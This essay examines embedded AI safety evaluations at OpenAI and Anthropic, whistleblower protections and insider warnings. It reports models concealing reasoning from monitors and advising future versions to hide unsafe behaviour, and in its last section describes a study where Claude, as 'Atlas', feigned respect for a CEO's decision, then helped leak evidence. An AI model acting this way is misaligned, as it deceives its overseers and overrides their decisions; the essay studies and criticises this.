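Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the access OpenAI gave it too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so Apollo's own reports will be better evidence of what happened.

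There is still a good case for the terms. No law required OpenAI to admit these groups, and the access is a large improvement on what came before. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total, while six people from Apollo working for four months will have about 500 working days. The three researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human's. A narrow question also suits some evaluators, such as Transluce, which does not need the company's private messages to determine whether a test for deception works.

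OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, and employees make mistakes. An engineer might repeat a rumour about another team's results, and publishing it in a report would give it undeserved authority. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement.

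These are good reasons to check employees' accounts before publishing them, but they don't justify letting OpenAI keep an account out of the report. Apollo could publish the account as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's reply, as newspapers do. Under the present terms, the evaluators can discover fairly easily that a test was weak, but they would struggle to discover that someone left a result out.

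### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its own programme a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

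Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

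In the missing-test example, METR could probably read both the test records and the release summary, question the staff who wrote them, and publicly report the omission. Neither document is likely to be in a protected category. As written, these terms are much better than OpenAI's for exposing a withheld result.

They apply to only one evaluator. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio found that the chapter omitted a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens, Anthropic could stop it from publishing that finding. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

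Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but a bank cannot choose its regulator or end the inspections. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This standard is sensible but hard to meet when the developers have most of the money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building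 capacity for such work. It acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Some of Anthropic's money could go into a common fund that pays evaluators whatever they find, so that they would not lose their next contract over a harsh report.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Evaluators usually depend on employees to tell them where to look, but until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from speaking out. In May of that year, Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. A non-disparagement clause is broader than an ordinary confidentiality clause because it can cover true criticism that reveals no secret.

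Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign although most of his family's wealth was at stake. After the story broke, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and released most former staff from the clause. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out against those who complied.

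In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism of the company over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, credits the campaign with influencing California's SB 53.

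### Whom the law protects

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee can disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. The developer may not punish the disclosure or use a contract to prevent it.

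An engineer would have a strong claim to protection under SB 53 if they tested a model's ability to help with a nerve agent and then saw the project lead leave the failed result out of the board's summary. A tester who thought GPT-4o was too flattering would not, because flattery is not a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also would not cover a marketing employee who saw the nerve-agent result by accident, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government.

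SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or independent evaluators. It would therefore not protect an OpenAI employee who told Apollo about a missing test, even if Apollo was working in the same office. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over how they had shared information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff may now hesitate to speak freely to an evaluator. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting disclosures to evaluators whom the developer has admitted under a confidentiality agreement.

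Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI's directors could have learned about Microsoft's India test through such a channel. But with quarterly reporting, a warning sent a week before release might not reach the board until the model had been in use for months.

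The EU protects more people. Since 2 August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. In limited circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports about AI models in November 2025. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but may find it difficult to enforce European protection against an American employer.

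The AI Whistleblower Protection Act could fill some of the gaps in US law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also bar employers from making workers sign away these rights. Unless Congress passes the bill, workers have to rely on state law and on older federal statutes not written with AI in mind.

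AIWI has published 22 whistleblowing cases at technology companies, six with named people and 16 anonymous. In most of the named cases, the person first reported the problem internally. AIWI found that all six named cases affected the company, for example through product changes or public scrutiny. This overstates how often whistleblowing has an effect, because a researcher looking for known whistleblowers will rarely find someone whose warning a manager quietly ignored. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

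### Warnings from unnamed staff

In November 2026, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises the report, which cited more than two dozen sources. The sources said that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

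An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". In IBTimes UK's summary, neither spokesperson denied that the models behaved as the sources described.

Two dozen is a large number of sources, but it doesn't show how common their opinion is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% thought the models were too dangerous, that would still be 100 people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to reporters. Several sources may also have been describing the same incident, or repeating what a colleague told them. Without names, readers cannot tell who ran the tests and who only heard about them. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since SB 53 does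 not protect disclosures to journalists.

The claim about concealment has some independent support. According to UA.News, OpenAI itself reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The claim that models were sometimes impossible to control is harder to assess, because it could mean anything from ignoring an instruction to escaping a test environment. The sources were warning about models that nobody had yet decided to release, so their account does not show that either company overrode a result. Their account would matter much more if one of those models went on sale and its system card did not mention the behaviour.

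### A Claude model that leaked a safety result

AI agents, as well as employees, might now come across a suppressed result inside a company, because developers increasingly give agents access to email and internal files. In a study published in July 2026, Anthropic researchers tested what such an agent would do with evidence that a new model was unsafe. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes one of the study's scenarios.

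The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and placed it in a fictional version of Anthropic's alignment team, with access to staff messages, calendars and research files. They told it to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". In the scenario, Atlas then came across conflicting results from a safety evaluation of a forthcoming Claude model.

Atlas raised the matter with the team, then emailed a simulated Dario Amodei to make sure he had seen all the evidence. He replied that he had reviewed it and "decided to proceed". Atlas said it respected his right to decide, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to raise the concern outside the company, coached her on whistleblowing methods and helped her leak the information.

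The Bureau did not report how often Claude behaved this way, and a single transcript shows only that a model can do so. Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, also warned that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He thought Anthropic had an incentive to present AI models as dangerous. The instruction to do the right thing "even when it's hard" could have pushed Atlas towards defiance.

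There is a case for what Atlas did because, on the evidence it had, a company was about to release a model that appeared to have failed a safety test, and the usual channels had not worked. Many people would admire a human employee who leaked the result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead researcher, accepted part of this argument: "Good on Claude, it's saving the world from a dangerous model being released". But he called the behaviour "clearly an example of AI out of control", because nobody had told the model to leak anything or to coach someone else to do so, and a later model might act on worse motives. Anthropic also described the behaviour as misaligned.

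Lynch's view is stronger. The results conflicted, and the chief executive may have had a good explanation that he did not put in his email. He had also seen the evidence, so this was an overridden result, and Atlas could not know that the company would hide it from the public. If a model leaked whenever it suspected a cover-up, many of its leaks would also be mistaken, because real cover-ups are presumably rare. Suppose the model sees 1,000 release decisions, ten of which involve a cover-up. If it recognises nine of the ten but wrongly suspects 2% of the others, it will leak about 29 times, and about 20 of those leaks will be mistaken.

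Atlas also misled the person it answered to by telling him it respected his decision and then working against it. A developer cannot safely use an agent that does this, even for good reasons, because the developer cannot rely on its assurances. Jenny would have faced the consequences of the leak. Depending on who received it, SB 53 might not have protected her, whereas a report to the attorney general could have been protected.

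Atlas was right to raise the concern with the team and then with the chief executive. It could also have openly refused to do further work on the release. Developers could also let agents send concerns to the people who handle anonymous staff reports. A human who can see the rest of the evidence would then decide whether to take the matter to the board or a regulator.
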